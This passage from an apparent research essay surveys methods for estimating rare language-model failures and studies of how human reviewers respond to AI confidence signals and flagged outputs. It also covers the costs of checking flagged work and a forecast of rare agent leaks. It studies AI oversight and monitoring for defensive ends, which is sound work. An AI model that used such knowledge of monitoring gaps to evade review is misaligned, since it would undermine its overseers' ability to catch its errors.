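A developer might try to calculate how likely rare failures are instead of waiting for them to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this *low probability estimation* in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their work and the diamond-in-the-vault problem both came from the Alignment Research Center.

Wu and Hilton gave three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each kind, they asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods they compared could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to expect even one case where the token came out on top.

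*Importance sampling* looks for inputs that cause the rare output. It draws inputs $x_i$ from a distorted distribution $Q$, in which such inputs are common, and then corrects for the distortion. With $P$ for the original distribution, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ causes the output}].$$

Suppose the distortion makes the relevant inputs 100,000 times as likely, and 100 of 1,000 draws cause the output. Each of those 100 draws is weighted by 0.00001, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

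The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses hidden states and does not need to find any such input. Wu and Hilton's main version records the final hidden state for each of $n$ ordinary inputs and splits it into a part along a direction that favors the rare token and a remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives $n^2$ artificial hidden states, about 4.3 billion in this case. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token, which assumes that the two parts vary independently.

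Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that use hidden states. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work backward from, finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

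Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, looked at how the estimates fail on the same three models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method works in stages, starting with typical hidden states, keeping those that come closest to producing the token, creating variations of them and repeating. A probability of one in 100 million can then be estimated as eight successive steps of one in ten. The results were closer to the truth on average but more scattered from token to token. Someone worried about underestimating the risk of a catastrophe might still prefer extrapolation, which tends to overestimate.

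Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated from a network's weights how the distribution of its internal values changes from layer to layer, without using any samples. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer, which is what overseers would want. However, the networks were simple and untrained, with random weights.

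Work on ordinary language models mostly relies on their outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adapted importance sampling to full answers and needed at most about a tenth as many samples as brute force. Their tests included hallucination rates. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare behavior across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

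Such forecasts can be very wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports a forecast of the highest probability of a leak that was too low by 10.1 orders of magnitude. After the researchers trained the model to fail in a more regular way, the forecast was too low by only 0.4. That example was unusually favorable. Over 200 random splits of the same data, the typical error fell from 5.3 to 2.6 orders of magnitude, which is still a factor of about 400.

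Ordinary mistakes pose a further difficulty because a program has to recognize them. Checking whether a summary is misleading is harder than checking whether the top token is X. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model's judgment could define the failure, for example whether GPT-4 classifies a program as buggy. But if the judging model wrongly flags one correct program in a thousand, the method cannot show that bugs occur once in 10,000 programs.

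These methods also estimate only how often a system fails. That estimate would help overseers decide whether to check at all, since Lijo's calculation depends on the error rate, but they would still need a separate signal to identify which outputs are wrong.

### Do people catch more errors when they see a confidence figure?

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge from facts such as age, education and working hours whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each person judged 40 more. A control group had no help, and four other groups saw predictions from an AI system that was right 80% of the time.

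| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Their averages were also slightly higher than the AI's own 80%.

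Scores rose because people who saw the AI's confidence were more willing to follow it when it was right, not because they caught more errors overall. The researchers had picked the wrong predictions so that the confidence figure was suitably low in about half of them. In those cases, seeing the figure reduced the odds that people followed the AI by 39%. In the other half, the AI was overconfident, and seeing the figure nearly tripled those odds. The two effects roughly canceled out. Making people more willing to follow correct predictions helps with a system that errs 20% of the time, but it adds very little with one that errs once in a thousand outputs.

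In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), part of the same team revisited these results and recommended showing doctors how a system performed on similar past cases. They described this as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The 2025 figures only weakly support that claim. The odds of following overconfident wrong advice were 1.9 times as high for people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases as for people who saw only the prediction. They were 2.8 times as high for people who saw the confidence figure, but the difference between the accuracy and confidence groups was not statistically significant.

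Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how often people rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one. They split 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten visual puzzles. Four groups had help from an AI that was right on six of the ten, so each of these groups saw 80 wrong answers. People who saw the AI's probability for each option rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 30 of the 80 cases (37.5%), compared with 13 (16.2%) for people who saw a written explanation.

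The difference looks large, but across the four groups with AI help it was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, which may have made different kinds of mistakes. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, the order reversed. People recovered from 47.5% of errors with explanations and 35.0% with probabilities, and even in the best group more than half of the errors went uncorrected. Readers can check a verbal argument step by step, but that may be harder with a description of a visual pattern.

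Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a program would have done if it had used the probabilities directly, accepting the AI's answer when the gap between the AI's top two options was large and otherwise keeping the person's answer. On the visual puzzles, its accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people made every decision. But it would have recovered from slightly fewer errors (31.2%). As in the income study, the improvement came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers.

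Other experiments give mixed results on whether people pay attention to confidence at all. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, well-calibrated scores raised the accuracy of 184 people on logic puzzles by 20%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people the verdicts of a supposed lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the less people followed it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying.

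Explaining the confidence figure may not solve this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on it. However, in *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found that 200 participants learned to correct for an AI's miscalibrated confidence through repeated experience, but someone who oversees a very reliable system would have few mistakes to learn from.

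### When the AI is unsure

A warning signal matters most when the AI is unsure, which is when its advice did harm in one large experiment with professionals. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays, but this did not improve their accuracy on average. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the more than 225 radiologists. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly that nothing was wrong, but when it was uncertain they became less accurate than they were without it.

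The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and mistakenly treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. To illustrate the second mistake with invented numbers, suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI each put the chance at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The right estimate is still 30%, since the AI has added no new information. Treating the two estimates as independent gives 62%.

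The study concludes that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. This suggests letting a program use the warning signal to decide which outputs a person sees, without asking the person to interpret a probability. The radiologists were using an image classifier, so people who review written work may not make the same mistakes.

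### Flagged and unflagged cases

Reviewers may also miss errors that the signal flags. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted 26 wrong scores among an AI's ratings of teaching videos and told 12 experts to verify the ratings, not copy them. The experts' agreement with each rating separated planted errors from sound ratings with an AUROC of 0.77. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. If reviewers fixed flagged errors at that rate, they would stop only about three of the ten errors in the first example, even though the signal flagged eight.

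False alarms could make this worse. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested mammogram readers on the same cancers in two settings, and they missed more of them when 1% of cases had cancer than when 50% did. If one in 63 flagged outputs is wrong, reviewing them is much closer to the 1% setting. The signal would give reviewers less to read, but they would still be looking for something rare.

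A signal makes planting errors far more practical. Adding about 48 planted errors to the 508 flagged outputs would make one in ten wrong, whereas reaching the same share across all 10,000 outputs would take 1,100. Nobody has shown that one in ten is enough to keep reviewers alert, and the mammogram study did not test rates between 1% and 50%.

Radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for decades. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists in one study rejected 97.4% of the marks, yet introducing the software raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%. So experts can sometimes benefit from a signal that is nearly always wrong. But in a 2015 study of several hundred thousand mammograms, Constance Lehman and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy from such software in routine use.

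The marks may also lead people to miss cancers that the software has not marked. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that this happens because people search the marked area first and other areas less. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that searching the image before seeing the marks partly remedied this. People who did so missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks immediately, and they raised no more false alarms.

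That remedy is unavailable when the signal is meant to save people from reading everything. If 508 of 10,000 outputs are flagged, reviewers deliberately leave the rest unread. This is acceptable only if the organization can tolerate the errors that remain in the unflagged outputs, two in about 9,500 in the example. Checking a random sample of those outputs could reveal a serious failure, such as a signal that has stopped working after an update, but the sample would have to be very large to show that the error rate had doubled.

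### What the signal would have to achieve

The argument for a warning signal goes through if checking the flagged outputs is worth the time, the errors left in the rest are tolerable, and reviewers find most of what the signal catches. The requirement on the signal itself follows from the earlier formula. If a check takes $V$ minutes and an escaped error costs $c$, the flagged outputs are worth checking when

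$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{V}{c-V}.$$

With Lijo's figures of 27 and 600 minutes, and one error in a thousand outputs, $s/f$ must be at least 47. A signal that catches 80% of errors can then flag at most 1.7% of correct outputs, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. If the system improves to one error in 10,000, the limit falls to 0.17%. A signal good enough for today's system may therefore be too weak for a better one, unless errors also take up more time or checks become quicker.

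Quicker checks may be the easier goal. If a signal pointed to one doubtful figure in a brief, a reviewer would check one line instead of nine, which would take 3 minutes instead of 27, and the required ratio would fall from 47 to 5. An AUROC of 0.9 would then be enough, if it also held for single figures. But when Subhnil and colleagues tried to locate the faulty step in a mathematical solution, their method did little or no better than guessing from the solution's length.

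The catch rate has to be measured on natural errors by the system in use, and a rough estimate takes about 60 of them. It has to be measured again on new errors after any update that changes the hidden states. Published tests are still far from these conditions. The models that Xi, Subhnil and their colleagues studied got between 6% and 93% of questions wrong, so their results are weak evidence of how a signal would perform on a system that errs once in a thousand outputs.
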